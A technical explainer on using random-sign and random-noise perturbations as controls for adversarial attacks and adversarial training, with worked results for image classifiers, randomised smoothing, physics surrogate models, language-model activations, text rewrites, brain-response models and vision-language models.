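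Any improvement under noise widens the gap if accuracy under attack stays the same. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang and colleagues, proposes a method that did better than standard adversarial training under random perturbations and slightly worse under PGD. Both differences widen the gap, although the first is an improvement.

The gap also depends on clean accuracy. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a gap of zero, because no perturbation changes its answer. In the table, the adversarially trained network is 11 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images, which accounts for part of its smaller gap at ε = 0.03. Testing only images that both models classify correctly removes this effect, but the gap still depends on ε.

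Two models that make identical decisions can have different gaps because their input dimensions differ. This happens with the classifier described earlier that averages blocks of copied pixels. Suppose an image is 0.05 from a flat boundary before each pixel is copied into a 2 × 2 block. At ε = 8/255, the enlargement reduces the chance that random signs flip the label from 5.5% to 0.07%, while FGSM stays exactly as effective.

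For ranking models, the separate curves of accuracy under noise and under a strong attack are more informative than the difference between them.

### Which experiments would justify a claim of reliance?

Each claim needs its own test, and each test needs a control.

| Claim | Experiment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training created the sensitivity | Measure how often the attack changes the trained network's predictions | The same test on an untrained copy |
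| The direction isn't a quirk of one network | Try the attack on networks trained from other random starts | Random signs on the same networks |
| The direction carries information about labels | The relabelling experiment with fixed targets | The same relabelling with random signs |
| The model uses the direction | Remove the direction from clean images and measure accuracy | Remove other directions along which images vary as much |

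In the relabelling control, the perturbations contain nothing to learn from, so the new network should learn to match the visible objects to the wrong labels and score close to zero on clean images. If it scored well, it would be learning the correct labels from something other than the attack's direction.

Removing a direction takes more care because the gradient differs from image to image. The tester can collect attack perturbations from many training images, find the few directions that account for most of their variation, and then give every test image the same average value along those directions, so that the model can't use them to tell images apart. The control must remove a similar amount of variation, because images vary much more along some directions, such as overall brightness, than along others. If accuracy falls much further than in the control, the model was using the attack's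 directions. For the digit classifier with 400 black pixels, removing the attack's direction would change nothing, because every clean image already has the same value along it.

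## Does training on random signs protect a model?

Training on random signs alone gives a model almost no protection against a gradient-based attack, but researchers still use it as a control for adversarial training. Adversarial training might help simply because any noise acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Random sign perturbations of size ε are as large as FGSM's. If a network trained on random signs remains vulnerable while one trained on FGSM images does not, the direction of the changes must matter.

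Goodfellow and colleagues expected that training on random noise would fail to protect a model. Noise with a mean of zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including the loss gradient, so to a first approximation it leaves the average loss unchanged, and many draws lower it. They describe adversarial training as searching the noisy versions of an image for those hardest to classify.

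A linear classifier with two classes shows how weak the noise is. Its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score difference. FGSM lowers m by ε‖w‖₁. Random signs leave m unchanged on average, and the average loss rises only because the loss curve bends. The rise is about

½ · ε²‖w‖₂² · p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class. Take the earlier CIFAR-10 example with ε = 8/255, ‖w‖₂ = 1 and m = 1. FGSM raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.905, while random signs raise it by an average of 0.0001. Training on random signs is then nearly the same as training on clean images.

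Even a network that learned to handle the noise could still have a decision boundary well within FGSM's reach, as the flat-boundary example showed.

### The two original experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested random-sign training on MNIST at ε = 0.25 with maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. An unprotected network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. The error rate was 86.2% after training on random signs, 90.4% after training on uniform noise and 17.9% after adversarial training. The two noise results lie on either side of the unprotected network's, so the small gain from random signs may be due to chance. The adversarially trained network misclassified only 19.6% of FGSM images computed on the unprotected network, so masked gradients don't explain its low error rate.

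Kurakin and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet. They altered half of the images in each training batch and then measured accuracy under FGSM.

| Altered training images | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| Truncated Gaussian noise | 76.6% | 38.3% | 34.4% | 31.8% |
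| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

The last row is a better comparison than training on FGSM itself, because label leaking would distort the FGSM result. Training with either kind of noise left the network slightly worse off than training with no protection. With 50,000 test images, the difference is too large to be sampling error, but it could come from variation between training runs.

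The 76.2% score did not carry over to stronger attacks. Under an iterative attack towards the least likely class at 8/255, a network with the same one-step training scored 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an unprotected one. Under another iterative attack, it scored 23.5%, slightly below the unprotected network's 26.4%. The experiment shows that perturbation direction matters for resisting one-step attacks, but one-step training did not make the network robust.

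In the *PRBench* results described earlier, PGD training gave a network substantial robustness to AutoAttack, while training on uniform noise gave none. *Make Some Noise* found that training on uniform noise did raise accuracy under PGD at small ε, but was not very effective at larger ε.

### Noise before a gradient step

Noise is more useful when combined with a gradient. PGD training is slow because every step of the attack needs another forward and backward pass through the network. FGSM training needs only one such step, but it often ends in catastrophic overfitting, where accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly drops to about zero. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under FGSM rising rapidly at the same time.

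Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure and proposed a random start to avoid it. Their method, now usually called RS-FGSM, has four steps for each batch:

1. Add uniform noise between −ε and +ε to each input value.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image and take one sign step of size α.
3. Cut the total change back to the ε limit.
4. Update the network's weights on the resulting image.

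They trained CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
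| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Starting from the previous batch's perturbation instead of noise gave 42.37%, so the start doesn't have to be random. A random start also doesn't always prevent the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

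Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that it makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. With α = 1.25ε, the perturbation's average squared L2 norm is about 79% of FGSM's. They also found that FGSM training with a random start falls behind PGD training at larger perturbation limits. At 16/255, its accuracy under PGD attack was 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD training.

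*Make Some Noise* provides evidence against this explanation. Its method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε, then takes a gradient step of size ε from the noisy image without clipping the result to ε. On average, the noise adds 4ε²/3 per value to the squared norm and the gradient step adds ε², for a total 7/3 of FGSM's. Despite these longer perturbations, N-FGSM avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every limit up to 16/255. At 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 48.12% for N-FGSM, 46.08% for RS-FGSM and zero for FGSM. Shortening the perturbation therefore can't be the only way to prevent the collapse. The paper suggests that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth, so a single gradient step remains an effective attack during training.

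The noise adds little robustness where FGSM training is already stable. At ε = 6/255, networks scored about 54% under AutoAttack whether or not they were trained with it. The noise may also matter less for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, since *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found plain FGSM stable up to ε = 12/255 when adapting pretrained models.

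#### Results from 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same networks and training settings. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Weight averaging means testing a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
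|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 s |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 s |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s |

The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images. That version can come from before a collapse, which is why FGSM scores above zero here. RS-FGSM was unreliable on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs. N-FGSM beat plain PGD training, but the benchmark applies weight averaging to the fast methods too, so the last row is the fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM came within 2.7 points of that row in little more than a quarter of the time.

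One of the strongest recent methods uses random signs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) starts each training attack with a random sign step of ε/2, takes a gradient step of size ε, and clips the total change to at most ε. Each input value therefore moves in the gradient's direction, by ε if its random sign agrees with the gradient's and by ε/2 if it disagrees. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM used a shorter gradient step, so inputs whose signs disagreed returned to their original values.

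The random start was not enough to prevent collapse. Even when Pan added loss terms that keep the network's outputs for clean and attacked images close together, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Pan then reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best. With the resets, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training with weight averaging. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

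Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss but destroy robustness. In an FGSM-trained network, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead proposes that the network overfits to the training perturbations as it would to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that controls its output.

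### Voting over noisy copies

Training on noise alone can provide a guarantee if the noise is strong and the classifier also uses noise when it makes predictions. This method is randomised smoothing. A base network classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the base network gives one class for a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

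R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius R is 1.16.

This is the flat-boundary formula from earlier, with an error rate of 1 − p. Here it gives a guarantee about the vote, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote. The base network can still make errors much closer to the image. In practice, a finite sample gives only a lower bound on p, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, usually 99.9%.

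Random signs can't replace the Gaussian noise in this proof. When an attacker shifts an image slightly, the Gaussian noise around the original image overlaps with the noise around the shifted one, so the votes for the original limit how much the votes for the shifted image can differ. Random signs produce only the corners of a cube around the image. The corners around the shifted image are almost always different points, so without further assumptions about the network, the votes for the original wouldn't limit the votes for the shifted image at all.

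The base network has to classify very noisy images well. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves a 224 × 224 colour image by an L2 distance of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on the same Gaussian noise. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), certified accuracy drops sharply without such training, but the training requires extra computation and lowers clean accuracy.

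Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guarantee that holds out to at least the given radius. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a noise level for each image and use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove noise before classification. The table compares their ImageNet results with an earlier denoising method's results at a fixed noise level, and with the 2019 results, which use the best noise level for each radius.

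| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Denoising, σ = 0.5 | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 48.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 17.0% |

The fixed-noise method scores zero at a radius of 2.0 because 10,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 certify a radius of only about 1.6. More noise would extend the radius but lower accuracy at small radii. Much of the gain since 2019 also comes from larger pretrained models.

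The guarantees require a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, and took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies.

Smoothing does far worse than adversarial training at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.74 covers every perturbation within that limit. Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of images at a radius of 1.75, while PGD training with weight averaging scored 50.49% under AutoAttack at the L-infinity limit. The certified figure is a guarantee that also covers many perturbations outside the L-infinity limit. The AutoAttack figure is the share of images on which one set of attacks failed, so a stronger attack could lower it.

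## How is the comparison made outside image classification?

Random signs suit images because every pixel value has the same scale, the attack is allowed to change all of them, and a small change doesn't alter the correct label. Outside image classification, one of these conditions often fails. The same ε can't apply to a temperature in kelvin and a velocity in metres per second, some attacks are allowed to change only three input values out of a hundred, and a word can't change by a small amount. The random baseline then has to choose its changes at random within the same limits as the attack.

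### Scientific surrogate models

A surrogate model is a neural network that takes milliseconds to predict the result of a slow physical simulation. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, tested four surrogates for a heat exchanger of a type studied for advanced nuclear reactors. Each takes 102 inputs: the velocity and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat flowing through the wall at 100 points. From these, it predicts the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points, with an average test error of 1.3% to 1.5%.

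The attack may change up to k inputs. Each new value must lie within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data, which gives inputs with different units a common scale. The attack uses differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. It maintains a population of candidate changes, combines them to make new ones, and keeps those that alter the model's output most. The attack succeeds if the output differs from the original prediction by more than 30% in L2 norm.

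The random control also replaces k inputs with random values within the same bounds. Roy and colleagues made 50 random draws for each of 310 test samples. The table shows the share of samples on which the random draws and the search each succeeded.

| Model | 1 input, random / search | 3 inputs, random / search | 10 inputs, random / search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0.3% / 9.4% | 0.3% / 13.1% | 0.6% / 36.1% |
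| NOMAD | 0% / 8.6% | 0% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 62.3% |
| POD-DeepONet | 0.6% / 24.5% | 1.9% / 25.2% | 8.7% / 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 0.3% / 17.1% | 1.0% / 94.5% | 8.7% / 100% |

Each random rate corresponds to a whole number of samples, such as 3 of 310 for 1.0%, so a sample apparently counts as a success if any of its 50 draws succeeds. Roy and colleagues describe the random rates as 10 to 100 times lower than the search's, but for POD-DeepONet with ten inputs the random rate is only about 3 times lower.

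The control shows that a few faulty readings with arbitrary values would rarely move these predictions by 30%. It is weaker evidence about why the search does better, because the search also made many more attempts than the control.

#### Are 50 tries enough?

With three inputs, the search tests 120 candidates in each of up to 150 generations. That is up to 18,000 tries per sample, or 360 times as many as the control.

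For S-DeepONet, 50 random draws succeeded on 3 of 310 samples. If a single draw had the same chance of succeeding on every sample, that chance would be about 0.019%, and 18,000 draws would succeed on about 97% of samples, slightly more than the search did. If only a few samples were vulnerable to random changes, 18,000 draws might succeed on little more than 1%. Fifty draws can't distinguish these cases. The chances probably vary between samples, at least for some models. If they were equal for NOMAD with ten inputs, random draws with the search's budget would be expected to succeed on every sample, but the search itself succeeded on only 62.3%.

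For POD-DeepONet, the number of tries probably explains most of the difference. Nearly all of this model's sensitivity is to a single input. If the control picks inputs with equal probability, 50 draws that each change one input will miss the sensitive one on about 61% of samples. The search has up to 6,000 tries. With 6,000 draws, the control would change the sensitive input about 59 times, and the most extreme of 59 random values would usually be close to the end of the permitted range, so the control would probably succeed about as often as the search.

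A fair control with 18,000 draws on each of the 310 samples would take only a little over three hours, because S-DeepONet takes 2.1 milliseconds per prediction.

#### Which inputs change, and by how much?

The search also selects which inputs to change. S-DeepONet processes the 100 heat values in order and is most sensitive to the last few, where the search concentrates its changes. Three inputs can be chosen from 102 in 171,700 ways, so random draws rarely pick the three most sensitive.

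A second control could keep the three inputs that the search chose and randomise only their new values. The closest equivalent of random signs would set each input to its upper or lower bound by a coin flip. Three inputs have only eight such patterns, so a tester could try them all. The cancellation that makes random signs weak on images would be slight, because ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ can't exceed √3, or about 1.7, when only three inputs change. If this control succeeded nearly as often as the search, most of the search's advantage would come from choosing the right inputs.

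The bounds limit each input's new value, not the size of the change. An input at its training average can move by at most one standard deviation, but an input that starts two standard deviations below the average can move by three. The search can select large moves, so the actual size of the changes needs to be reported here, as it does for images.

Success is also harder to interpret here than in image classification, because the true flow in a heat exchanger depends on the velocity and temperature of the incoming fluid, whereas a small perturbation doesn't change an image's correct label. Roy and colleagues compare the new prediction with the old one, so some of the 30% change could be correct. Running the original simulator on the changed inputs for a subset of samples would show how much, and would take 45 to 90 minutes per sample.

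The random control also helps to assess PGD, a gradient attack, in the same study. On POD-DeepONet, random draws succeeded on 1.9% of samples with three inputs and 8.7% with ten. PGD succeeded on 0% and 6%, apparently in a smaller test. As with images, an attack that does worse than random draws has failed. Roy and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to the model's nearly flat gradients.

### Language model activations

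A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector that changes from layer to layer. These vectors, called activations, are continuous, so researchers can add a perturbation of any magnitude to them.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied multiple-choice questions that the language model Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after a rewrite. In this experiment, the targeted change corrects an answer instead of making it wrong. For 72 such failures, they moved the activation at the last token of the prompt, at layer 54 of 64, halfway towards the activation from the original question.

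The experiment compared this correction with random changes that matched its length to within 0.1%. One control used random changes in any direction, and the other used only directions at right angles to the correction. Each control was drawn eight times for each failure.

| Change to the activation | Average change in margin | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway towards the original question's activation | +2.153 | 51.4% |
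| Random direction | +0.013 | 2.78% |
| Random direction at right angles to the correction | −0.005 | 1.56% |

The control rates are consistent with averages over all 576 draws, with 16 and 9 successes respectively. Averaging makes the comparison fair because the correction had only one try per failure. If a failure had counted as corrected when any of its eight random draws worked, the first control's rate could have been as high as 22%.

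The two controls give similar results because an activation has about 5,000 entries, so a random direction is already almost at right angles to the correction.

Random signs would be a poor choice here because the entries have very different scales. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) describes "massive activations", in which a few fixed entries reach values thousands of times the typical size. A change of ±ε would be trivial for those entries and possibly large for the others. Matching only the total length of the change doesn't fully solve this. In a second model, Gemma 4 31B, Hu and colleagues found that random changes of equal length often disrupted correct answers, so they also tried corrections borrowed from other questions.

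#### Direction or distance?

A correction aimed at the original activation brings the current one closer to it than any other change of the same length would. Moving halfway leaves 50% of the distance, while an equally long step at right angles leaves 112%. The correction might therefore work simply because it moves the activation closer to a state that gives the right answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this confound when they compare a question's own correction with ones borrowed from other questions, and the same geometry applies to random directions.

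They designed a control on Gemma to remove it. Let e be the direction from the rewritten question's activation to the original's, and u a borrowed direction, both of length 1. The mirror image of u is

u′ = 2(e · u)e − u

This keeps the part of u that points towards the original activation and reverses the rest. Steps of equal length along u and u′ therefore end equally far from the original activation.

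Hu and colleagues applied both borrowed directions and mirror images at layer 38 and measured the distance from the original question's activation at layer 45. In 38 of 48 cases, the mirror images reduced this distance more than the borrowed directions did on average. Among the cases with wrong answers, borrowed directions corrected the answer in 10 of 192 trials and mirror images did so in 8. These results give no reason to think that corrections from real questions are especially good at restoring other answers, but they do show that the sideways part of the step affects what later layers compute.

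Some random controls succeed much more often than the one in the table. In another Qwen experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced only the sideways part of the difference between the two activations, taking its direction from a rewording of the same question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 33 of 44 answers, or 75%. Random rotations through the same angle corrected about 39%, probably because turning a harmful component in almost any direction removes some of the harm. A control that didn't rotate the harmful component would have made the replacement's effect seem more specific than it was.

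#### Controlling for the answer letter

A correction could also work by pushing the model towards a particular answer letter, whatever the question. To test this, Hu and colleagues took corrections from other questions with the same correct letter and applied them to the output of one attention component, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. For each of 37 failures, they applied its own correction once and four draws of each control.

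| Correction | Answers corrected |
|---|---|
| The question's own | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| From a question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| From a question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Random direction | 0 of 148 |

The random control alone could not distinguish an effect specific to the question from one specific only to the letter. The borrowed corrections suggest that the letter may account for a small part of the effect. The percentages are imprecise because the 37 failures come from only 23 original questions.

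### Why text has no ±ε

Text can't be changed by a small numerical amount without risking a large change in meaning. A model identifies each token by its number in a fixed vocabulary, and tokens with neighbouring numbers may have unrelated meanings, so adding 1 to a token's number could turn "cat" into a comma. A tester can instead add ±ε to each component of the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for it. But the result almost never matches the embedding of a real token, so it doesn't correspond to anything a person could type. The test therefore measures the network's sensitivity to changes in its embeddings rather than its robustness to changes in wording.

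For text, a random control can match the number of changes an attack makes instead of their size. If an attack replaces five tokens, the control can replace the tokens in the same five positions with random choices from the same list of permitted substitutes. Using the same list matters as much as matching the number. If the attack may use only synonyms but the control draws from the whole vocabulary, the control will often produce nonsense and could cause more errors than the attack because its limits are looser.

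Researchers can also compare whole rewrites that are meant to preserve the task. Hu and colleagues applied six published types of rewrite to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When the models had answered the original question correctly, Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8.1%) and Gemma on 185 of 2,568 (7.2%). These rates are a rough baseline for rewrites that nobody selected for their effect on these two models.

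Such a change must leave the task the same, which can be hard to judge. In an AI-assisted screening of 600 pairs of original and rewritten questions, only 261 met a conservative criterion for acceptance. When Qwen had answered the original question correctly, it failed on 8.6% of the accepted rewrites and 7.4% of the rejected ones, so faulty rewrites don't seem to explain the failures. Hu and colleagues treat the screening labels as preliminary.

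They also used a risk score, calculated from the model's activations and its clean margin, to search for rewrites likely to cause errors. The chosen rewrites failed 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a control group of rewrites with low risk scores. The eightfold difference therefore compares the two ends of the risk scale. Rewrites drawn at random from the same candidates would show how much the search improved on chance, and their failure rate would probably be between 2.5% and 20.0%.

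### Models of the visual brain

Neuroscientists use image networks to predict how parts of the human brain respond to pictures. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, tested models built from 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ones. Each model feeds a network's internal values into a linear formula, fitted to brain scans of four people, to predict activity in one of three regions, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively.

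The inputs are ordinary images, so the noise can match the attack in the usual way, but the output is a predicted response instead of a label. McNeal and Ratan Murty ran one attack to raise the response and another to lower it, then kept the larger absolute change. Most of their results use an L2 limit of 5, and a pilot study suggested that people could not notice changes within that limit. As a negative control, they used shuffled noise with the same magnitude and statistical properties.

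For a face image and a model based on CLIP ResNet-50, the attack pushed the predicted response in the face region to an extreme, while the shuffled noise had little or no effect. The plots show the same contrast for the other models. For a nearly linear model with 150,528 input values, random noise should typically change the response by about 1/388 as much as an L2 attack of the same length. This ratio can be measured directly from a continuous output, as it can from a classifier's margin.

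Keeping the larger change from two attacks gives the attack two tries. The control could also have two tries by adding and subtracting each noise pattern and keeping the larger change. This would make little difference for a nearly linear model, because the two changes would have almost the same absolute size.

McNeal and Ratan Murty also used noise to interpret a test of whether perturbations computed on one model affect others. They increased the perturbation size for each model until its own predicted response changed by a set amount, then applied the perturbations to the other models. Those computed on adversarially trained models transferred better, but they were also larger. The researchers compared them with noise of equal size and concluded that size can't explain all of the transfer. The perturbations also changed the images in recognisable ways, for example by making them more or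 less face-like.

All of these results concern predicted brain responses. The control shows that the models are sensitive to the direction of a perturbation, but only new brain scans could show whether people's brains respond to the same perturbations.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text, so a tester can add a random sign perturbation to the image just as for a classifier. The tester may need to measure a different outcome, though, because an attack can change the model's internal state without changing its answer.

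Ngnawé and colleagues studied 25 such models. In ten of them, some image tokens develop massive activations, which the researchers call visual spikes. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most one brightness level (1/255) could create or remove spikes in nine of the ten. The models' yes/no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts, so comparing only the answers would have shown almost no gap.

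Ngnawé and colleagues found that common image corruptions, which are untargeted, can also affect these spikes, often creating one or moving it to another token. Switching between two software implementations of the attention calculation changed whether a spike formed in up to 35 of 200 runs, even with no perturbation. A matched control at 1/255 would therefore need to use the same software as the attack, and a repeated run at ε = 0 would show how much spikes vary without any change to the image.

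The control should count created and removed spikes separately, because an attack can create a spike only on an image without one and remove a spike only from an image that has one. The share of clean images with spikes ranged from 1.7% to 100% among the ten models. At 1.7%, a test on 300 images would have only five from which to remove a spike.

A tiny random change can also serve as a reference for harmless variation rather than as a matched control. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses a pixel dither of one brightness level as this reference to judge how far a model's output probabilities have moved.

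### Matching bounds, support and tries

A good control in any of these domains has the same bounds as the attack, changes the same parts of the input, and gets the same number of tries. The table gives one such control for each of four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Bounds | Support | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over three surrogate inputs | New values within one standard deviation of the average | The three inputs that the search chose | Up to 18,000 draws per sample |
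| Correction to an activation | Equal length and, where possible, equal final distance from the original activation | The same token and layer | One per case, averaged over many draws |
| Attack on a predicted brain response | The same L2 and L-infinity norms | All pixels and colour channels | Each noise pattern added and subtracted |
| Replacement of text tokens | The same list of permitted substitutes | The same positions | As many texts as the attack tested |

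If the attack could choose which inputs to perturb, the comparison needs a second control that chooses them at random. The difference between the two controls measures how much the attack gains from its choice of inputs.

As with images, the random control needs the same budget as the attack when testing whether the attack beats blind search, but not when averaging over single draws. For a gradient attack, that budget can be measured in computing time. Roy and colleagues estimate that 100 steps of PGD take about 5 seconds on their surrogates, compared with 2 milliseconds for one prediction, so a control given equal time would have about 2,500 draws per sample.
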